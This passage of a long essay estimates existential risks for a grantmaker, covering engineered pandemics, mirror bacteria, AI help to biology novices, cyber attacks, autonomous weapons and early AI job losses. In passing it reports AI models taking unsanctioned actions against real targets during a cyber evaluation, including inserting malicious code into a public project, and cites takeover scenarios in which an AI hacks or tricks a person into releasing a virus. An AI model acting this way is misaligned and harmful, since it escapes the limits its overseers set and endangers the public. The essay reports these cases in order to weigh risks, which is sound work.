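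Several pathogens released together could do some of this, since people who resist one may not resist another. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that no existing disease combines extreme contagiousness, lethality, resistance to treatment and global reach, although each trait exists in some disease. A slow disease could also get past people's defences, because isolation doesn't protect people who are already infected when it begins. Jeff Kaufman, in a comment on Thorstad's post, contrasts "wildfire" pandemics, which are obvious but hard to stop, with "stealth" pandemics, which infect many people long before they do much harm.

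A determined attacker could continue after the first release and adapt in ways a pathogen cannot. But that attacker would need to stay alive, organized and supplied while everyone else's society collapsed, and would then be one of the survivors. Very few groups would want this. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state tried to make a weapon that could end humanity, though they think a government might be tempted to build one as a deterrent if the treaty banning biological weapons broke down.

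### Mirror bacteria

A pathogen that could live almost anywhere, without needing people to carry it, would be a more serious threat to isolated communities. Mirror bacteria might fit that description. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, which are mirror images like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. No laboratory has made one, and evolution can't, because it would have to flip every molecule at once.

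In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) says that most of them were sceptical of the danger at first. Some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Two of the scientists, writing for Think Global Health, say that the group included two Nobel laureates and that such organisms could exist within 10 to 30 years.

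Mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, might evade the immune system. Immune cells recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and in experiments mirror-image proteins did not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. If it barely responded to mirror bacteria, they could multiply unchecked. Their reversed molecules would also protect them from the viruses that infect bacteria, and perhaps from many of the organisms that eat bacteria. They could persist outside a host by feeding on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their own mirror images.

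Mirror bacteria could weaken several of the usual limits on a pandemic at once. Distance would protect people less if the bacteria were in the soil and water. Rare genetic resistance might not help if the bacteria avoided defences that everyone shares. Killing hosts would also do little to limit bacteria that can live without them. People who escaped infection could still starve, because the bacteria might infect crops and livestock.

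Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they do not predict extinction. Michael Kay, one of the 38, says in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there isn't enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk. The Russian-language news site KZ24, in *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, reports that British scientific advisers thought reversed molecules could help a bacterium evade immunity but make some ways of infecting cells harder. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, another forum post, points out that the warning does not extend to mirror viruses, which could not use the machinery of ordinary cells.

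If the scientists are right, people could do little after a release of mirror bacteria. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. Adamala and colleagues therefore want funders to refuse any work that aims to create mirror bacteria, while research on useful mirror molecules, such as longer-lasting drugs, continues. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make the organisms. These scientists have been holding meetings through a new body, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund.

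Governments have an unusual amount of time to act. In July 2026 the think tank RAND published a strategy for stopping anyone in the world from creating mirror life, and RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) calls prevention the only reliable defence. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* lists the strategy's reasons why someone might still try: a scientist might reject the warning or trust in containment, and a government might mistake the organism for a weapon it could control. RAND wants the United States to approach China first, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to avoid.

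No survey or model gives a probability that mirror bacteria will cause an existential catastrophe, but a funder can illustrate the calculation with assumed numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody creates a robust mirror bacterium by 2100, a 20% chance that, if so, it escapes and spreads, and a 5% chance that, if it does, the result is existential. The product is 0.1%. Each of those figures could be wrong by a factor of ten.

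### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three methods

Before the warning about mirror life, Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate the risk from biological weapons in general. They had no past extinctions to count, so they used three unrelated methods and compared the results.

In an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, participants gave a median estimate of 2% for human extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, compared with 0.05% for a natural one. People who attend such a conference probably worry about these risks more than most.

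Millett and Snyder-Beattie's next method started from a detailed study of research on dangerous pathogens, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in a US laboratory starts a global pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four because they assumed that a quarter of such research happens in the United States, which gave a 0.016% to 0.8% annual chance of a pandemic. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary.

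Finally, they extrapolated from past terrorism and war, where casualties roughly follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. For chemical and biological terrorism, that factor is about three. With one attack a year, the annual chance of an attack that kills more than five billion people is 5,000,000,000^−0.5, or about 0.0014%. They assumed that a tenth of such attacks would end in extinction. For war, they used an exponent of −0.41 and one new war every two years, and assumed that biological weapons would be responsible in a tenth of the worst cases.

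| Method | Existential risk over about a century |
|---|---|
| Survey | 2%, or 1 in 50 |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Power law, terrorism | about 1 in 7,000 |
| Power law, war | about 1 in 20,000 |

The survey result is more than 100 times the highest of the others and 12,500 times the lowest. The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. Changing the exponent for terrorism from −0.5 to −0.6 would cut the estimate about ninefold. The curve also counts injured people, which makes it an unreliable guide to how many people an attack would kill. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is the work of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose attacks killed 22 people and injured thousands.

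The power law also assumes that the same pattern holds up to billions of deaths. The barriers that protect the last survivors are a reason to expect large death tolls to be rarer than the curve implies, while new technology is a reason to expect the opposite. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that estimates drawn from past events leave out the main source of future risk, which is that advanced weapons may become much easier to make. They warn that their figures could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

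### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

Thorstad thinks that even these estimates have little credible support. He mainly criticises Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. Thorstad found that Ord's discussion in *The Precipice* contains familiar facts about accidents and weapons programmes, but no argument connecting them to extinction.

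The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons, but a specialist whom Thorstad quotes concluded that they never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. The laboratory study that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used considered at most 80 million deaths and did not discuss existential risk. Thorstad also doubts that states would build a humanity-ending pathogen as a deterrent, since they already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim. He disputes the claim by Ord and by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity.

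Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised several objections. Steven Byrnes replied that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and that nobody can yet have data on what amateurs will be able to do in a biology lab in 2085. Vasco Grilo, who had posted the essay there, answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve as well. Others challenged Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure. One noted that the claim rested on seven authors and a panel of four, and another pointed out that specialists in a forecasting tournament had put the risk at about 1%, which is not far from Ord's 1 in 30.

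Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology, sided with Thorstad. He argued that an attacker would need a large and sophisticated system to release a pathogen, and that laboratories that handle dangerous agents to develop defences are a main source of risk. Kaufman replied that a contagious disease needs only a small initial release, but he agreed that much past biosecurity work has probably made people less safe.

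The disagreement is hard to settle in public because a convincing account of how to cause extinction would also help someone do it. People who work on biosecurity therefore have good reason to withhold details, but outsiders then can't tell whether a detailed argument exists. Thorstad complains that he struggled to get people to say what the threat was supposed to be. The warning about mirror bacteria, published a year after his post, describes a mechanism and comes with a technical report of about 300 pages. It answers part of his complaint but doesn't give a probability.

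Thorstad seems right that nobody has justified 1 in 30, but the lower figures also depend on guesses. His *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) adds that people overstate the value of preventing one catastrophe when they ignore the others that might follow. That criticism applies to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years, but not to their estimates of the risk.

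### How much AI helps a novice

Since 2023 the most discussed reason to expect more biological attacks has been AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the best test so far of whether chatbots can teach laboratory skills. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory, with no instruction except safety training. The participants had five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

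Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Specialists and expert forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The chatbots often gave wrong answers about which genetic material to use, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further through almost every stage of the work. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, which includes the possibility that chatbots made success less likely.

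The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate steps into one project. On the other hand, the chatbots were from mid-2025, and 40% of the participants who had them never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. Better systems and more practised users could do better, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

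Chatbots help far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could use them answered more than 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those who could not. Some of the gap between the two studies must exist because knowing a procedure is different from carrying it out by hand. A high score on a biology test is therefore weak evidence that an AI system could guide a beginner through a laboratory.

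AI companies have nevertheless begun to treat this kind of help as real. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 put the model at CB-1 but below CB-2, and called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. The company thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also put Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September at CB-1 but below CB-2.

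A company has an interest in finding that its product falls below the higher threshold, since crossing it could require costly safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* asks Anthropic to let outsiders help design new tests for CB-2 and make their own assessments. It is also hard to know what would count as passing a test for inventing a new weapon, since nobody should build the weapon to check.

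### More attacks or worse ones

Help for beginners mostly affects how often attacks happen. A beginner who follows instructions for a known pathogen can do, at worst, roughly as much harm as that pathogen can, and every known pathogen leaves survivors. To make the worst possible attack worse, somebody would have to create something new, which is the subject of CB-2. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly distinguishes AI that coaches people through laboratory work from AI that helps discover pathogens with epidemic potential. Amodei, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, fears both that many more people could kill millions and that experts could do greater damage than before.

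If biological attacks became more frequent, the added risk of extinction would depend on what the extra attacks were like. Ord has suggested that cheaper biotechnology could increase the number of possible attackers thousands of times. If that multiplied attacks a thousandfold, and each had the same chance of causing extinction as in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law for terrorism, the risk would rise from 1 in 7,000 per century to about 13%. But the extra attackers would mostly be the least skilled, so their attacks would probably have small or moderate death tolls. The main exception is a cluster of attacks, which could overwhelm hospitals and governments and act like several diseases at once.

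A funder focused on deaths this decade would have good reason to spend a great deal on preventing frequent attacks, such as ones that caused a thousand-person outbreak every year and a million-person outbreak every ten years. But these attacks would add little to existential risk unless they made society much less able to deal with something worse.

### The range a grantmaker could defend

A funder can estimate the existential risk by multiplying the chance of a pandemic that kills more than half of humanity by the chance that the survivors then die out or never recover. A sceptical funder might put these at 2% and 0.5% for the period to 2100, which gives an existential risk of 0.01%. A worried one might put them at 15% and 20%, which gives 3%. An intermediate estimate of 5% for each gives 0.25%.

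The low end is close to what Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated from past terrorism, and a funder who goes much lower has to assume that decades of new biotechnology will add almost nothing. The high end, 3%, is close to Ord's figure, and going much higher would require a more convincing route to extinction than any researchers have published. Even 3% is less than half of the hopeful funder's 7.5% for superintelligence, and the other three risks would still have to make up most of the LessWrong post's 10–20% total for all four.

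The two funders differ by a factor of 7.5 on the chance of a huge pandemic and by a factor of 40 on what happens to the survivors. Their most important disagreement is therefore about whether any pathogen could threaten scattered communities at once, as mirror bacteria might. Adamala and colleagues propose studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which doesn't require making a mirror organism. If those experiments showed a strong immune response, a worried funder would have good reason to cut the 20% sharply.

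## Whether cyber attacks and autonomous weapons could be existential

Cyber attacks and autonomous weapons are harder to connect to extinction than pathogens are, because neither spreads from person to person or keeps killing for long after the attackers stop. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened. Cyber attacks and autonomous weapons could, however, make other catastrophes more likely, above all a nuclear war.

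A direct cause of existential catastrophe does harm that could itself be permanent, while a contributing factor raises the chance of another catastrophe that could be. A funder can estimate the existential risk from a contributing factor by multiplying the increase in the chance of the other catastrophe by the chance that it would be permanent. Suppose hackers raise the chance of nuclear war this century from 20% to 22%, and a nuclear war has a 5% chance of ending humanity's prospects. Hacking then adds 0.1 percentage points of existential risk. The total existential risk from nuclear war in this example is 1.1%, so a funder who attributed all of it to hacking would overstate hacking's contribution elevenfold.

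### Months without power, water or banks

The worst direct harm from a cyber attack would probably come from a long power failure. Water companies need electricity to pump and treat water, and filling stations need it to pump fuel. Hospitals would depend on generators, which need fuel deliveries. Banks couldn't process payments, so shops would struggle to buy or sell food even while warehouses still had some. If a large country went without power for several months, hunger, dirty water and untreated illness could kill millions.

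No cyber attack has come close to causing an existential catastrophe. Russian hackers caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2016, and engineers restored power within hours. In 2021 a criminal gang's attack on Colonial Pipeline interrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast for several days. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was an accident caused by a security company's faulty update, but it disabled computers around the world on the same day, as a global attack would have to. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, puts the losses at over $5 billion. By comparison, $5 billion is less than a ten-thousandth of the world's annual output.

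A cyber attack on banks could do harm without damaging any machinery. Economists at the International Monetary Fund, quoted in DebateUS's *AI Daily*, think extreme losses from cyber incidents could leave financial firms short of funding and raise doubts about their solvency. That could start a severe recession, but countries have recovered from many of those.

People would probably recover from a long power failure caused by a cyber attack, because the attack would leave most people, farms, buildings and technical knowledge in place. Engineers can wipe infected machines, reinstall the software and run some equipment by hand. Physical damage takes longer to repair, since replacing the largest transformers can take more than a year. For the loss to be permanent, repairs would have to fail nearly everywhere, for so long that people forgot how to make them. Countries use different equipment,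 and those that escaped the worst could help the others.

80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* concludes that even the most damaging cyber attacks on whole societies wouldn't come close to causing extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* introduces a researcher who has tried to work out how likely people would be to rebuild after civilization collapsed. A collapse that began with a cyber attack would be one of the easier cases, because many more people would be alive to rebuild than after a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic.

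### How fast AI hacking is improving

Hackers may have spared power grids partly because the most capable ones work for governments. Newman argues in *Cybersecurity and AI* that states have held back from attacking critical infrastructure, but that AI may soon let unaccountable groups carry out large, sophisticated attacks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on a simulated 32-step cyber attack. In April 2026 a model completed all the steps for the first time, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, a 30% success rate would mean the model got each one right about 96% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72% of its attempts. A small gain in reliability at each step could therefore make the model succeed most of the time. Even at 30%, an attacker who could try ten times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once,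 although defenders of a real network might notice the early failures.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, say that by March Anthropic had found nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model. In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale of dangerous capabilities and one that none of its earlier models had reached. The classification is more believable than a company's finding that its product is safe, since it gives customers and regulators a reason to worry. But it could also benefit OpenAI. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, says in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) that doomsday arguments help the leading labs recruit.

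The AI Security Institute has also had trouble keeping models inside its tests. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. In one, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project.

AI will also help defenders, since a model that finds a flaw can help someone fix it. Newman expects better defences, but he sees structural problems in how organizations develop, deploy and manage their systems. For example, a hospital that takes a year to install a fix gains little from learning about the flaw sooner.

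All this makes large attacks more likely, but as with biological attacks, greater frequency alone adds little existential risk. Even if week-long national blackouts became a hundred times as common, people could recover unless the blackouts came too close together for repairs to keep up.

### Nuclear weapons, stolen models and mistrust

Cyber attacks would most likely pose an existential risk by contributing to another one, according to 80,000 Hours. An attack might set off nuclear weapons, for example, or give a malicious group the information it needs to make a biological weapon.

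Breaking into a nuclear command system and ordering a launch is probably the hardest way for a hacker to start a nuclear war. According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND researchers concluded in a 2025 report that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They thought this could change if militaries included AI models in decisions about nuclear weapons, or if such models gained unauthorized access.

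Attackers could more easily break something that leaders depend on in a crisis. If a country's warning satellites stopped working during a war, its leaders wouldn't know whether the cause was a fault, a criminal gang or the first move of a nuclear attack. They would also find it hard to check whether someone had altered their reports or faked the voice on the phone. Hackers might cause this confusion without intending to, because spies and saboteurs both begin by getting inside a network, and a government that discovers an intruder can't easily tell which it has found.

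Hackers could also steal an advanced AI model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run it without the company's safeguards. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, explains why humanity's future could depend on information security. Theft could give dangerous biological advice to people who would misuse it. It could also eliminate a careful company's lead over its rivals, leaving it less time to test a model before somebody else built an equally powerful one.

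For a funder who takes superintelligence seriously, theft from AI companies could matter more than any blackout caused by a cyber attack. If thefts made companies rush, and this raised the worried funder's estimate of the chance of misalignment from 70% to 72%, their estimate of the risk from superintelligence would rise from 50% to 51.4%. That increase counts as risk from unaligned superintelligence, so a grantmaker who gives nothing to cybersecurity in general could still have good reason to pay for better security at AI companies.

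### A takeover that begins with hacking

80,000 Hours published Rodriguez's *How we get from AI cyberattacks to human extinction* in September 2026, with the subtitle "What a full AI takeover would look like, step by step". In a takeover the AI system chooses the goal, so Rodriguez's scenario belongs under unaligned superintelligence. A funder who also listed it under cyber attacks would count it twice.

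An AI system's skill at hacking would not lead to extinction if its goals were harmless. But a system aimed at taking control could try other methods even if computer networks were much more secure. Hacking is only one of several methods of takeover in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*. Better network security would be a partial defence, closing some routes to takeover and slowing others.

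Hacking also has to lead to some physical means of killing. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that the attempt would more likely fail, because one wrong ingredient, temperature or step can ruin the process. His objection is strong against today's chatbots but weaker against a superintelligence, which would by definition be far better than the best biologists. In this scenario a pathogen does the killing, so computer security can only interrupt the steps that come before it.

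The July cyber attack on Hugging Face was also a loss of control, and 80,000 Hours warns that an attack on a more critical target with weaker security might have done far more damage.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects what to attack using its sensors and a preset description of its targets. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, and many military drones aren't autonomous, because a person still picks the target by remote control.

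The worst direct harm from autonomous weapons would be mass killing at low cost. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a treaty, argued in a 2015 open letter that these weapons need no expensive or rare materials, so armies would mass-produce them and terrorists and dictators would eventually buy them on the black market. Anews reports that the UN human rights office recently gave a similar warning about armed groups and criminal organizations. A group needs many trained pilots to fly a thousand remote-controlled drones, but might need only a few people to launch a thousand autonomous ones.

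Autonomous weapons on their own could make genocide much easier, but they are a poor way to cause extinction. Suppose each drone costs $500 and half of them kill one person. Killing a million people would then take two million drones and $1 billion, which many governments could afford. Killing all eight billion would take 16 billion drones and $8 trillion. Bacteria copy themselves for free, but factories would have to make every drone. Somebody would also have to transport the drones to within range of every village while people hid, shot them down and bombed the factories.

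Autonomous weapons could instead cause a permanent catastrophe by changing who holds power. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on civilians, and rulers who depend on soldiers have to allow for that. A small group with an automated army would not face that limit, so it could seize power that nobody could take back, especially once AI had replaced most other workers as well.

### Faster wars between nuclear powers

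Autonomous weapons could also contribute to a nuclear war. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at one in three, and thinks extinction is more likely if the countries involved have new weapons of mass destruction. Leaders might take more risks if they expected to lose machines rather than soldiers. Machines can also react to one another faster than people can intervene. If two navies had autonomous defences near a disputed island, one system might mistake a turn for an attack and fire, the other might fire back, and dozens of ships could sink before the commanders understood what had happened. Both governments would then have to decide whether to stop a war that neither had chosen to start. If one of them feared that it was about to lose its nuclear weapons, it would have a reason to use them first.

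Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* predicts that autonomous drones and automated military command will become a serious danger somewhat later than AI-assisted cyber attacks and biological weapons, because those depend more on software. However, an arms race can be dangerous before anyone deploys the weapons. 80,000 Hours cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report which found that a state's belief that its opponent has new nuclear capabilities can be enough to upset deterrence.

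A simple calculation shows how much speed could matter. Suppose a nuclear power has one serious false alarm every five years, and its officers catch all but one in a thousand. The chance that a false alarm starts a war is then 0.02% a year, or about 1% over fifty years. If automation left officers so little time to check that they missed one in a hundred, the chance over fifty years would be 9.5%.

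Automation could also lower the risk. *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks*, a forum post, suggests that automated command might make some decisions more precise and considered, while creating new dangers of rapid escalation. AI might also get better at telling real missile launches from false ones. In the calculation above, a system that cut false alarms to a tenth would bring the 9.5% back down to 1%. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued on an 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. The effect of automation on the likelihood of nuclear war seems to depend largely on whether armies use the time it saves to check their information or to strike sooner.

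### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A week of talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to continue the work for two more years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop an international instrument and recommend whether to make it legally binding.

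About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 member states work by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, tried and failed to start formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

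The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Human Rights Watch accused the governments of putting off the problem. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call at the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument, so the obstacle is a few military powers and a rule that lets them block it.

Even a successful treaty might do more to prevent cheap mass killing than to prevent nuclear war. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. A predictable system that attacked only ships and radar stations would fall outside that ban, yet it could start the naval war described above. To prevent that, the restrictions would have to cover such systems, and the countries most likely to fight such a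 war would have to accept them.

In its report on military AI, Founders Pledge advises donors to concentrate on strategic risks, including effects on nuclear stability, and on the states most likely to build these systems, rather than on getting as many countries as possible to take part. The November talks seem to support that advice. If the United States and Russia refused to join a treaty, it could still make autonomous weapons less acceptable elsewhere, and perhaps keep some away from armed groups, but it would do little about the weapons most likely to draw nuclear powers into a war.

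### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launch

A funder who doubts nearly everything said about superintelligence can still want people to keep control of nuclear launches, because the danger requires only that a government trust an ordinary, flawed AI system too much in a crisis. A system built to respond automatically would leave no one to catch a false alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was false and did not report an attack.

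Keeping people in control of nuclear launch decisions would help against dangers such as hacked warning systems, rapid escalation between drones and an AI system trying to start a war for its own purposes. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so an agreement would need the cooperation of far fewer governments than a general treaty on autonomous weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. RAND's finding that the present safeguards work is also a reason to act early, since it is probably easier to keep AI out of launch decisions than to remove it once armies depend on it.

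A promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear decisions could mean very little. If an officer has six minutes to decide and sees only a summary written by an AI system, the summary would nearly determine the decision. Useful work would have to cover what information leaders see, how they can check it and how much time they have. One country also can't easily verify what another has put inside its command system. And nuclear commanders already have strong reasons to avoid accidents, so some of the work a grant pays for might happen anyway.

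Funding for network security won't necessarily protect nuclear command. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) is spending $100 million over five years on security and emerging technologies, including defending power grids, water systems and hospitals against AI-enabled threats, but its announcement does not mention nuclear command.

Reducing the risk of nuclear war would have a large benefit even without counting future generations. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, lowering its probability by one percentage point would save 10 million lives in expectation. If one such war in ten would also end humanity's prospects, the same reduction would lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. Human control of nuclear launch therefore deserves consideration as a separate cause, which a funder could easily miss by asking only whether to support "autonomous weapons" or "cyber".

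### How much risk each one carries

No reliable forecast separates the direct risks of cyber attacks and autonomous weapons from the risks they pose through nuclear war, so a funder has to choose the probabilities. For the period to 2100, a sceptical funder might give a 0.1% chance to a cyber attack that shuts down most of the world for months, and a 0.1% chance that people would never recover if it happened. A worried funder might choose 2% and 1%. For mass killing with autonomous weapons on a scale that threatens civilization, the sceptical funder might choose 0.1% for both probabilities, and the worried funder 1% and 2%.

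The sceptical funder estimates that cyber attacks add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war, that autonomous weapons add 0.5, and that one nuclear war in a hundred would be existential. The worried funder's estimates are 2 points, 5 points and one in ten. The 5-point estimate for autonomous weapons is lower than the figure in the false-alarm example because better sensors would probably offset some of the danger.

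| Existential risk to 2100 | Sceptical funder | Worried funder |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks, directly | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Cyber attacks, through nuclear war | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| Autonomous weapons, directly | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Autonomous weapons, through nuclear war | 0.005% | 0.5% |

The worried funder's figures add up to 0.74%, which is slightly too high if some wars would involve both hacking and autonomous weapons. Nuclear war accounts for at least nine-tenths of each risk. If the worried funder assumed that one nuclear war in a hundred would be existential, rather than one in ten, the total would fall to 0.11%. Better evidence about whether people could recover from a nuclear war would therefore change the estimate more than another test of hacking skill.

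The table leaves out seizures of power with automated armies. It also leaves out stolen AI models and takeovers that use hacking, because those raise the risk from superintelligence. If we take the worried funder's 3% for engineered pandemics, the first three of the four other risks add up to less than 4%. The fourth, mass unemployment and the loss of political power that might follow it, would have to add more than six percentage points for the total to reach even the bottom of the 10–20% range in *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*.

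## Mass unemployment and the concentration of power

In 2016, when Open Philanthropy first made AI a major priority, it ranked job loss below misuse, in which people turn powerful AI to harmful ends, and accidents, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he expected job loss to do less extreme damage, to be somewhat less neglected, and to develop gradually, which would leave time to respond. He called the ranking tentative and said it could easily change.

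### Job losses so far

Young workers show the clearest signs of trouble. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, analysed records from the American payroll company ADP. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI, where AI could do many of the tasks, and grew about 10% in less exposed occupations. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

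The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. It comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread job losses across the economy.

AI may not be the main cause of the decline in junior hiring. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes David Deming, a Harvard economist who says the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release and suspects remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains when they control for remote work and interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

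Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in graduate unemployment in US government survey data for June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for jobs, compared with earlier summers. If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment should have jumped by now. It also showed no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching did not change the result.

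The two findings are compatible. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and becomes a sales representative for a building firm instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment doesn't rise. So far, AI may have changed which jobs young people get more than whether they find work.

The evidence from Europe is mixed too. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes a study of French job vacancies by the credit insurer Coface and a jobs observatory. Since ChatGPT's release, each extra 10 percentage points of exposure to AI was associated with 12.4% lower vacancy growth within the same sector, and vacancies for experienced workers did about as badly as those for junior workers. That need not contradict the American finding, because an employer can stop recruiting experienced accountants and still keep the ones it has. But the *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch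 finds that most of the gaps in exposed jobs fade outside the technology industry and outside the United States.

Total job losses from AI remain small. In an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, 11% of firms that use AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms that don't (Infobae, *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos*, 2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 American layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) compares these with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centers. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, though The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* attributes the fall to a smaller workforce.

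### Karnofsky's three reasons, ten years on

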